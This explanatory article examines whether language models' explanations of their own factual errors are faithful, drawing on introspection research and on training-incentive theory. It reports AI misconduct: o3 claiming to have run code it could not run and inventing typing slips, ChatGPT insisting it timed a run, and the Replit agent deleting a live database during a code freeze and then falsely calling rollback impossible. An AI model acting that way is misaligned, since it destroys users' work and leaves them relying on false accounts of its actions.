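# How faithful are language models' explanations of their own factual errors?

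## What a faithful explanation of an error would have to do

Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes make factual errors. A factual error is a false statement about the world, whatever the cause. A hallucination is a factual error that consists of invented content presented as fact, such as a book that does not exist. When a user points out an error and asks for the reason, the model usually gives one. A self-explanation is a reason of this kind, which a model gives for an answer after producing it.

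People act on a model's explanations of its own errors. A user who reads "I had no access to the document" will upload the document, and one who reads "I was overconfident" may ask for more caution next time. Either step helps only if the stated cause produced the error.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network, called a forward pass, turns the text so far into a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a hundred-token answer takes about a hundred forward passes. The software need not pick the most probable token. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) explains that ChatGPT sometimes chooses at random among the top candidates, which makes its prose more varied. During each pass, the network computes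 many intermediate numbers, called activations, one layer after another. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer, and they generate it token by token in the same way.

The network acquires its abilities in two stages. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and it learns both facts and the phrases people use to explain their mistakes. Later training turns it into an assistant. For ChatGPT, this meant fine-tuning on human feedback, which rewards coherent, accurate and harmless answers. Both stages adjust the same weights, the network's internal settings, and neither leaves a record of which document or rating shaped which answer.

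### Five reasons for one wrong date

Take an invented exchange. A user asks an assistant when the Suez Canal opened, and the assistant answers 1859. The user replies that it opened in 1869, which is correct, and asks why the assistant got it wrong. (Work on the canal began in 1859, so the false date is not a random one.)

The assistant might write that it produces likely-sounding text and 1859 sounded likely, that it had no encyclopedia to consult, or that it answered with more confidence than it should have. It might also write that it took the question to be about the start of construction, or that it had the right date and copied a digit wrongly. Any of these explanations would be accepted in conversation, but they are different claims about what caused the error. Testing each one requires a different intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input or an activation to see whether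 the output changes.

| Stated reason | What it claims about the cause | Intervention that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern-matching | A familiar association, here between the canal and 1859, outweighed the right one | Weaken that association inside the network and leave the rest alone; the answer should move to 1869 |
| Missing access or knowledge | The right date was neither in the text nor recoverable from the weights | Supply the date and the error should go; ask in many other wordings without supplying it and the error should stay |
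| Overconfidence | The basis for the date was weak, and the model answered where abstention (declining to answer because one does not know) was the better course | Make abstention more attractive, or strengthen an internal signal of uncertainty; the model should abstain here and still answer what it gets right |
| Misreading the question | The network processed a different question from the one the user asked | Ask in which year ships first used the finished canal; the answer should become 1869 |
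| A slip in a process | The right date was present at an earlier step and got lost at a later one | Find the right date at the earlier step and restore it at the later one; the answer should come right |

Some of these are harder to confirm than they look. Supplying the date would correct almost any kind of error, so that correction alone isn't evidence that the model lacked the knowledge. We also need to check whether the model answers 1869 when the same question is asked in another form. If it does, it had the knowledge. Overconfidence, even where it is real, explains why the assistant gave a date at all, but not why it gave 1859. The copying explanation is the most specific of the five and therefore the easiest to refute. It is wrong if no document was open and the assistant had written no earlier step, because the assistant then had nothing to copy.

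### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it names causes that produced the answer, and plausible if readers find it convincing. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, stress that an explanation can have either property without the other, and that a wrong answer can have a perfectly faithful explanation. They also cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. Plausibility is easy to measure by asking readers, but faithfulness is hard to measure because, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes, there is normally no known true explanation to compare with.

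A small experiment shows how easy it is to slip from judging a model's answer to judging its explanation. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short exam answers and asked them to match each to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written in a formal, hedged style, and the weaker models mostly took that answer for an adult's. Lee then told the models the correct ages and asked what had led each to its choices, right or wrong. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 explanations. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical. Of its 114, 68 contained some form of the word "stereotype", and 108 opened by thanking the user. Yet in the plain version of the task, this model had the highest stated confidence of the six and the lowest accuracy, 23% compared with 33% for guessing.

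These numbers do not establish Lee's conclusion that self-explanation is better understood as a genre of plausible text than as a readout of the process behind the answer, though it may well be right. A model that errs by stereotyping and then says so has explained itself faithfully, however often it errs. Testing whether an explanation is faithful would require changing the suspected cause. For instance, DeepSeek V4 wrote that it had treated a grammatical slip as a sign of adolescence; an experimenter could correct the slip and see whether the guessed age changes.

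Lee did try a related change before the models answered, adding one sentence to remind them that writers adapt their style to their audience. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, which suggests that some of its errors came from mistaking style for age. The same sentence made no detectable difference to DeepSeek V4, but that model was already performing at chance, which makes it a poor subject for this test, and the test used only three texts.

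### The contrastive test

An explanation of an error has to identify a difference between the error and the cases the model gets right. "I predict likely words" accurately describes how the assistant arrived at 1859, but it applies equally to the same assistant's correct answer about the Panama Canal, so it cannot by itself explain why only one was wrong.

Many stock reasons fail this contrastive test. "I cannot look things up" does not explain the Suez error if the assistant could not look up the Panama Canal either. Pantsar and Fabry consider hardware faults and software bugs unlikely causes of factual mistakes. On their view, a chatbot is designed to work most of the time by detecting general patterns, and it goes wrong on content that fits those patterns badly. The same process produces right and wrong answers, so pattern-matching explains an error only if the explanation is more specific.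 For example, 1859 appears beside the Suez Canal's name in many texts because digging began that year, while no rival date is so closely associated with the Panama Canal's opening. An explanation this specific has the advantage that it could be shown to be false.

Whether a reason explains an error depends on which contrast the user has in mind. The user may want to know why the model said 1859 rather than 1869, why it gave a date rather than saying "I don't know", or why it made an error about Suez but not about Panama. A reason can explain one of these and be useless for the others. "I was overconfident" can explain why the model answered instead of abstaining, but only if its confidence was unwarranted here in a way that it was not elsewhere. In Lee's data, DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88 out of 100 and showed no detectable relation to whether the answer was right, so high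 stated confidence does not distinguish that model's errors from its correct answers.

Researchers who look for the causes of errors already compare failures with successes. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) gives a diagnosing model two attempts at the same mathematics problem, one that reaches the reference answer and one that does not, and asks for the exact step where they diverge. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) uses prompts to look for features of the text that distinguish the questions an AI system gets wrong from those it gets right. Both methods produce candidate causes, and it takes an intervention to tell which are real. For example, the failed questions may be longer than the others and also about rarer subjects, even if only the rarity causes errors.

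Interventions also have problems, and Herrewijnen and colleagues list several. The same input can give different outputs on different runs, and removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also give the same answer after an experimenter deletes the words the answer supposedly depended on, because the model falls back on what it learned in training. Getting 1869 once from one rewording of the Suez question is therefore weak evidence of a misreading. The experimenter needs to do many runs and compare them with runs on rewordings that don't change the meaning.

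### What a later forward pass can draw on

The assistant generates its reason in new forward passes, after the ones that produced "1859" have finished. What information is available in these new passes?

When a model explains its error, it can draw on the visible text (the question, the wrong date, the correction and the request for a reason). It can also draw on its weights, which hold whatever it has learned about canals and about language models in general, and on stored results from the earlier computation. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the mechanism. Attention is the only operation in the network that lets tokens affect each other. Each token has a query, a key and a value, which is the content it contributes. Attention compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it to determine how much of each one's value to mix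 in. The software stores the keys and values of past tokens at each layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step.

So the later passes can access activations computed when the network processed the question, and the correction does not overwrite them. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states formally that the internal states at earlier positions stay the same whatever tokens come afterwards. Even if the software discards the store and reprocesses the conversation, the same model computes the same states from the same text, apart from rounding.

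The trace does not include the final ranking of candidate tokens, in which 1869 may have come a close second, though it includes much of what produced that ranking. It also does not identify training documents. If a provider removes hidden reasoning between turns, the activations for that reasoning are lost too.

A model may have information about its own internal states without using it to answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted a concept in the stored activations of an earlier turn, stopped interfering, and then asked the model whether anyone had planted one. When they asked only the question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3%, against 0.2% when nothing had been planted. Yet the network's later-middle layers carried a clear signal of the concept, which faded before the output. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might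 detect a planted concept, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9%, with few false alarms. A planted concept is not a factual error, but there is no obvious reason to expect models to report the causes of their errors more reliably.

A model can produce a fluent account of an error from the visible text alone. In an exchange from the AI Weirdness blog post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the user reproached ChatGPT for having advised a start-up, a month earlier, to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologized, though no such conversation had taken place.

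### Whether such outputs are explanations at all

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that models' self-explanations are not really explanations, because an explanation must draw on facts about the training data, weights or activations involved in the output. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and generates another text that fits the request. Sarkar argues that if information about the earlier prediction is not accessible during that run, it is "theoretically impossible" for the new text to reflect it. He calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to describe.

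The argument depends on the condition in its "if" clause. The condition holds for training data, because a forward pass cannot look up which documents shaped the weights. It holds only in part for activations, because later passes attend to stored keys and values. Herrewijnen and colleagues drop the condition and say flatly that models lack access to their internal processes, which is more than the architecture supports. A weaker claim is still true and useful. Nothing forces the new text to depend on the old activations, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

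Sarkar also concedes that people rarely explain themselves by mechanism either, which others can use in reply. A driver who missed a turn says she was looking at a cyclist, and we accept this without an account of her neurons. Such explanations appeal to content, meaning what the person noticed, wanted or believed. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) similarly allows that someone who says "I chose this response because it was helpful" may be accurately summarising a perception that accompanied the choice, without having identified the cues that produced it. By this standard, "I took you to be asking about the start of construction" can be faithful without mentioning activations, but only if the answer would have been different had the question ruled out that reading.

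People's own reasons often fail that requirement. The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None of them mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. The four pairs were identical, so they could not have been chosen for differences in knit, weave or sheerness. An explanation that sounds sincere but is constructed afterwards, rather than drawn from the process that produced the choice, is called a confabulation.

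Another of their studies is closer to the Suez case. Students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected word (here Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said things like "Tide is the best-known detergent". Tide was equally well known to the students who had not memorised the pair, so its fame cannot explain why the others named it more often.

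Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the cue was often only one cause among several, so a student who pointed to Tide's fame may have named a real and weightier one. They added that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly. Later studies of people's reports conflict, and *Self-Interpretability* (2025) cites some in which people accurately reported how much weight they gave to different attributes in a decision. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that the stocking study concerns the psychological causes of a decision, whereas the proper object of introspection is the process of deciding. The objection changes little here, because a user who asks why the date was wrong is asking for a cause.

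The most useful part of Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper is its proposal that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outside observer's. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a job applicant's file and rated her. The experimenters had varied five details in the file, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee at the interview, and the women then reported how each detail had influenced them. For ratings of intelligence, their reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, but observers who had never seen the file and guessed how such details would affect someone reached 0.98. For ratings of how likeable the applicant was, the women's reports correlated at −0.31 with the true effects, and the observers made much the same errors. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on commonly held theories about what influences people.

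A historian who read the Suez conversation could guess that 1859 came from the start of construction. If that guess is right, the assistant's identical statement is also right, and it is faithful even though it could be produced without examining the model's internals. Faithfulness therefore does not require privileged access, meaning information about a model that the model itself can use but an observer of its inputs and outputs cannot. Experiments on privileged access have to rule out explanations that such an observer could also have given. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that an accurate self-report can also come from a stored fact about the model, without any monitoring of the decision, so experiments may have to rule that out too.

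## What deployed assistants have said about their own errors

Some self-explanations mention events outside the network, such as a program that ran or a key the model mistyped. Anyone who has the logs or knows which tools the model had can check whether those events happened. If they didn't, the explanation is false regardless of the model's activations. The richest collection of such explanations comes from tests of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

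### Code that never ran

In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit research lab Transluce tested a version of o3 shortly before its release. o3 is a reasoning model that writes a chain of thought before each answer, and OpenAI hides that text from users. The model had no code tool in these tests, so it could write programs but not run them.

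While talking to the model, human testers noticed that it described actions it could not have taken. The researchers then built automated investigators, language models that play the user, and had them hold many more conversations designed to draw out the same behaviour. They also tested other OpenAI models this way. False claims of having used a code tool were more common in reasoning models, such as o1 and o3-mini, than in non-reasoning models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

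In one exchange about modular arithmetic, the model gave a wrong result and claimed to have obtained it by running code. When the user supplied the right one, the model accepted the correction but still claimed to have run the code, and blamed the discrepancy on mistyping: "I fat-fingered the input".

This very specific explanation implies that the model had a code interpreter, that it entered a number into it, and that the number differed from the one in the question. The model had no interpreter, so the other two claims cannot be true either. If it had had one, someone could also check the explanation by reading the tool's log. They could also try likely typing errors to see whether any produces the model's wrong answer, since a mistyped input gives the right answer to a slightly different problem.

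In the Transluce transcripts, the model also blamed copying errors. In one conversation, it offered a large number as a prime and, after the user showed that it was not, said it had made a mistake copying the number from the program's output. In 71 transcripts, it claimed to have used an external laptop, which would explain why the chat showed no sign of the code.

The figure of 71 does not measure how often o3 makes such claims in ordinary use, because the investigators were steering towards them and the model was an early version without a tool that the released product had. The transcripts do show that o3 could invent a mechanical slip, in detail and repeatedly, to explain a wrong answer. The actual cause of the wrong remainder is unknown. It was most likely an arithmetic mistake in the model's hidden reasoning or forward passes, but nobody outside OpenAI could check.

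### When the reasoning is gone

Transluce's researchers proposed several reasons for the behaviour. One is that OpenAI's software removes the model's hidden reasoning from the context after each answer. When the user sends another message, the model receives the earlier questions and its own visible answers, but not the reasoning text that led to those answers.

Suppose that o3 worked on the remainder through several hundred tokens of hidden reasoning and dropped a digit halfway. By the time the user asks what went wrong, that reasoning is no longer in the text, and the keys and values that the network stored for it are gone too. The network first computed the keys and values for the visible answer while the reasoning was still there, so they could have carried some trace of it, but after the removal the software has to compute them again from the shortened conversation. The model then has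 about as much information about its mistake as a reader of the chat does. The researchers suggested that it therefore has to come up with something plausible, and that this contributes to the invented slips.

They did not test the idea, and it is at most a partial explanation. Removing the reasoning would explain why the model could not give a true account of the dropped digit, but not why it wrote about a typing error instead of writing that it had no record of how it got the number. It also does not easily explain the original claim to have run code, because in cases where o3 made that claim in the same message as the answer, its reasoning was still in the context.

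The comparison between o3 and GPT-4o fits the hypothesis but is only weak evidence for it, because the models differ in their training as well as in whether they have reasoning to remove. A proper test would run the same conversations twice on a reasoning model with public weights, once with the reasoning kept and once with it deleted, and count the invented slips in each.

Transluce also considered that a model trained mostly with a code tool may keep writing as if it had one when the tool is switched off, and that training may reward a confident guess over an admission of inability. The model may also be writing what a person would have written. Programmers who report a wrong number often say, truthfully, that they mistyped something, and pretraining text contains many such replies. "I fat-fingered the input" would be unremarkable from a programmer, and is false only because o3 wrote it.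 All of these causes could be acting together.

### The Replit agent and its rollback claim

An assistant that has tools can still be wrong about them. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted the application's live database during a "code freeze", when Lemkin had told it to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

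The factual error came afterwards. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduced posts in which Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him Replit's rollback function did not cover databases. The agent also told him recovery was impossible in this case because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin later tried the rollback, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide describes the rollback as undoing database changes too.

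Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent made its mistakes because it lacked access to the proper internal documentation, and that the company would now force it to search there. This is the "missing access" explanation, this time from the developer, and it is sensible but incomplete. Lack of access may explain why the agent didn't have the right answer, but it doesn't explain why the agent called a rollback "impossible" when it could have written that it did not know whether one would work.

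The agent's explanations were mostly about the deletion, which is an action and not a factual error, but they show how much of such an account an outsider can check. It listed the command it had run, the instruction it had ignored and the freeze it had broken. A log would show whether all of that was true, and Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. According to Fortune, it panicked in response to database queries that returned nothing.

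Logs don't record panic, but the agent's claim that it "panicked" could be tested if it is taken to mean that empty results made the agent more likely to run drastic commands. An engineer could restore the project to its state before the deletion and run the agent many times, with empty results in half the runs and normal results in the other half. If deletions were more common in the runs with empty results, "panicked" would be a loose but roughly faithful description. Without such runs, it is only how a person might describe the deletion.

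Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account of the deletion. He had believed it, and for a while he thought his data was lost even though a working restore function was available.

### How the question shapes the reason

Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin discovered the deletion, he asked the agent whether it had really wiped the whole database without his permission during a freeze. The agent replied that it had done this "without permission during an active code and action freeze". Nearly everything in this confession was already in the question. The question correctly described what had happened, so the confession was accurate, but the agent could have written it without checking any records. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so readers cannot tell how much else in the agent's account repeated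 his wording.

Asking a model about an error it never made helps separate the effect of the question from the effect of the error. AI Weirdness tried this several times with ChatGPT, including in the giraffe chief executive example. In another attempt, AI Weirdness reproached ChatGPT for having advised planting radishes too late in the season. ChatGPT had given no such advice, but it apologised and said it had used generic "after-last-frost" timing, better suited to tomatoes or beans.

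The radish example is better evidence than the giraffe example, because a model might treat a giraffe in the boardroom as an invitation to play along, while a complaint about radishes is ordinary. ChatGPT gave a specific reason why the advice would have failed for radishes and worked for beans, and a gardener would find that reason sensible. The explanation cannot be faithful, because there was no advice to explain. One conversation does not show how often this happens, but it shows that a user's complaint can be enough for a model to produce a detailed and believable explanation.

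Users can also dictate the attitude an assistant takes toward its error. In late December 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. Another user asked it to write a "heartfelt apology note" explaining what had happened, and Grok wrote that the image resulted from "a failure in safeguards" and that xAI was reviewing the matter. Several news organisations then reported that Grok had apologised, but Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) pointed out that most left out the prompt. When a user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote that the image was just pixels and that people who couldn't handle innovation should log off.

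The two letters show that Grok's apology is no evidence of "a failure in safeguards", though that explanation may be correct, since Grok would have written something similar for anyone who asked for contrition. Techdirt goes further and concludes that a language model cannot confess to anything and only produces plausible responses. The letters don't quite prove that, because a press officer could also write both on request and would still know which was closer to the truth. Techdirt found no sign that xAI was changing anything, and quoted *Wired*, which days after the apology counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress that Grok had published in under five minutes.

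Users' questions about an error carry assumptions. "Why did you ignore the document?" presupposes that the model had the document, while "What led to that date?" presupposes much less. An experimenter could measure the effect of the wording by asking a model both kinds of question many times after the same error and comparing the reasons it gives. If the stated cause changes with the wording, at least some of the reasons are wrong.

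### Grok's reasons for its suspension

That comparison happened by accident in August 2025, when X, the social network where Grok answers users in public, suspended Grok's account for less than half an hour. Many people then asked the chatbot why. In one reply, which Gizmodo (2025) quoted, Grok attributed the suspension to "inappropriate posts" and wrote that xAI had since removed them. In another, it denied that any suspension had occurred and called the story likely misinformation. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X* reported that Grok dated a screenshot of the suspension notice to July, and BOOM reported that Grok blamed the suspension on reports by "pro-Israel users".

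The explanation that drew the most attention was Grok's claim that X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) reported that Grok also mentioned technical bugs and wrong answers that users had flagged, and that there was no official explanation. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that Grok did not know why it had happened.

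Only the denial is clearly false, since users had seen the suspension notice and Musk acknowledged the suspension. The other reasons are harder to judge than the coverage suggested. PC Gamer's *AI chatbot once again transforms from super genius into stupid tool* treated it as obvious that the suspension was an accident and that Grok was repeating the sort of reason people give for suspensions. Grok probably was repeating such reasons. But Musk might also have used "a dumb error" to describe an automatic filter that wrongly acted on the posts about Gaza, in which case the political reason would have been right. Neither X nor xAI published anything that would settle the question.

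Grok was in a worse position than o3 because X had decided to suspend the account. Even perfect introspection could not have revealed the reason, so Grok would have had to read it somewhere. The case is therefore a poor guide to how models explain their own factual errors, but it illustrates a simple check. If a user asks the same question in several separate conversations and gets incompatible reasons, the user knows that some are wrong, but not which reason is true. Agreement would prove much less, because a model can invent the same reason every time.

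### Denials and admissions

In the spring of 2026 a TikTok user, Husk, asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time him while he ran a mile. It made up a finishing time and insisted that it had kept track. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was shown the video in an interview and called the problem "a known issue". He said the voice model could not start a timer and might need another year before that worked well. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* (2026) says the model produced the time without being able to measure it.

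Husk then played Altman's statement to ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year*. ChatGPT replied that Altman was talking about some voice models, but that it did have the capability. Husk asked it to time another mile and announced almost at once that he had finished. ChatGPT told him his time was 7 minutes and 42 seconds.

The correct explanation for this error would have been "I had no access to a clock." Altman had just said something close to that, but the model rejected it. Models therefore do not always cite missing access when a user challenges them, and a model can be wrong about its tools even when it has the correct information. The evidence is a few conversations that a comedian chose to post, though Altman's remark confirms that OpenAI had seen the problem elsewhere.

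Other models admit that they made something up. In *Hilariously Bad LLM Responses*, Cohen reproduces a conversation in which a chatbot had cited paintings as examples of a colour and got at least one wrong, Titian's *Bacchus and Ariadne*. When corrected, it wrote that it had learned about paintings from descriptions in its training data and could not check colours by looking. The user asked whether it hadn't occurred to the chatbot that the other paintings might be wrong too. It agreed and added, "I don't actually know what colors are in any of these paintings".

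This reads as more honest than a story about a laptop, and part of it is correct. If the chatbot could not view the pictures in that conversation, it could not check its descriptions against them. But that was also true of every painting it described correctly, so the limitation does not explain why it got this one wrong. The broader admission may be a factual error too. A model trained on descriptions of famous paintings has probably learned some of their colours, and someone could test this by asking about each painting in a fresh conversation and comparing the answers with the pictures. The chatbot also wrote that it had named further paintings to "recover" from its first mistake. The transcript can show that it named them after the mistake, but not why it did so.

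Like the apology for the radishes, the chatbot's admission that it knew nothing about any of the paintings followed the user's suggestion. An admission prompted this way explains the error no better than blaming a typing mistake does.

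## Why training produces factual errors

Explanations such as "it was my training data" or "I was pattern-matching" concern how models learn, so no log can confirm or refute them, and the evidence for testing them is mostly statistical. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known account of how training produces factual errors in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, none of them in autumn, when Kalai was born.

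### From judging statements to generating them

Their argument starts with pretraining and assumes that the training text contains no false statements, though developers never have such text. Errors arise even then, because writing only true statements is in a sense harder than telling true statements from false ones. The proof shows how to use any language model to classify statements as true or false, then compares the difficulty of the two tasks.

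1. Take all the plausible texts that a model might write. Divide them into a set V of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors.
2. Build a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each item valid or false.
3. Let the language model take the test. It assigns every text a probability, so count a text as labelled "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set.
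4. Compare the mistakes on this test with the errors the model would write.

A mistake on the test can be a false text that the model accepts. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes an accepted one with a probability above 1/|E|, so it counts at least twice as much in the model's writing as in the test. The other possible mistake is a valid text that the model rejects because it gave the text too little probability. If the model's probabilities match the training text overall, the probability missing from that valid text has gone to other low-probability texts, and nearly all of those are false. Together these give a lower bound:

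error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text the model writes is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items it labels wrongly. The ratio |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is 2/364, or about half a percent. The last term, δ, measures calibration in a weak sense. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that falls above the threshold in step 3 and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if there were a gap, the model could predict the training text better by scaling some probabilities up or down.

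If a model mislabels 10% of the test items about birthdays and δ is 1%, then at least 20% − 0.5% − 1%, or about 18.5%, of what it writes about birthdays is false.

Given this bound, "I was pattern-matching" seems an odd explanation for a factual error. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. But a model that never read a person's birthday cannot tell the right date from the others, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues add that the proof does not depend on a model writing one word at a time. The bound applies to any system fitted to the distribution of human text, so "I only predict the next word" doesn't identify the cause either.

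The bound also allows a model to avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know", because δ is then large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. A program that answered questions using a table of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The theory so far therefore explains why pretraining leaves a model disposed to make up birthdays, but not why later training doesn't remove that disposition.

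### Facts that appear once

For facts with no pattern behind them, the same paper gives a more specific result. Let s be the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next item in a sample will be something new from the share of items seen exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear once, then about a fifth of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the data does not contain. A base model has learned that people usually answer such questions with a date, so it gives one, and it is nearly always wrong.

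Kalai and colleagues summarise this as an error rate of at least 20% when 20% of the facts appear once. The correction terms lower this minimum, mainly for small samples. With a million training examples, the third term is about 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum is under 8%. With a billion, the term is half a point and the minimum is about 19%. The paper also proves that some calibrated model has an error rate close to the bound, so the bound can hardly be improved in this idealised setting.

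"It was my training data" can therefore mean either that the data contained the false statement or that it contained the right answer too rarely. The first does happen, for instance with popular misconceptions, but the theorem supports the second as a cause and holds even when the data contains no false statements. A user would correct a source in the first case and supply one in the second.

Neither explanation covers every error. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the question contains all the information needed to answer it. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to the model reading text as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled out the word letter by letter in its chain of thought, correctly counted one. The two models also differ in training, but the comparison makes it unlikely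 that a shortage of data caused the error.

Models have also been notorious for inventing book and article references. Writers advertise their real publications on web pages, CVs and publication servers, so few should appear only once in the training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the paper, concedes that the once-only result doesn't explain these errors. It suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

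### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks the information to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its grading scale may still rank "I don't know" below a decent answer that contains factual errors.

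Suppose a model takes a 100-question test that gives one point for each correct answer and no penalty for errors. It is certain to get 60 questions right, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right. It scores 60 if it abstains on those 40 and an average of 70 if it guesses. Under this scoring, even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

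If each wrong answer loses one point, guessing gains 10 points and loses 30, so the model that guesses scores 40 and the model that abstains scores 60. The two strategies tie when the penalty is a third of a point, because the 30 wrong answers then cancel the 10 points gained from correct guesses.

The general rule follows in two lines. If p is the probability that an answer is right and L is the penalty for a wrong one, then answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, and abstaining earns 0. Answering is worthwhile when

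p > L / (1 + L)

With no penalty for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is zero. A penalty of 1 raises it to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule with a threshold of 85%, in which a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. It cautions that such a rule creates an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its chance of being right.

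Penalizing errors also reverses the ranking of real models. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −56 per hundred questions against −5 for GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini never to abstain, which didn't change anything the model had learned, its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%.

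*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 made-up names of bacterial species and asked how much they knew about each, with "NA" as a permitted answer. The share of names for which a model claimed some knowledge ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. No model could have known anything about these species, so "I had no information about it" would be true of every model but would not explain why some went wrong so much more often than others.

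Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring gives models an incentive to guess, but they do not retrain a model under different scoring to test this. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) comes closer to such a test by changing the reward used in training. Standard training on short factual questions gives a reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong or uncertain one. In this experiment, an explicit expression of uncertainty also earned one, while another term in the training kept the model close to its earlier behaviour. Afterwards the model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and on 27.5% of GPQA, a set of hard science questions, mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong. This is good evidence that rewards in training affect whether a model guesses, but it does not show that benchmark scores are why today's assistants guess.

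This does not mean that a model calculates odds while it answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, included the scoring rule in the question for 12 versions of small open models and varied the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right.

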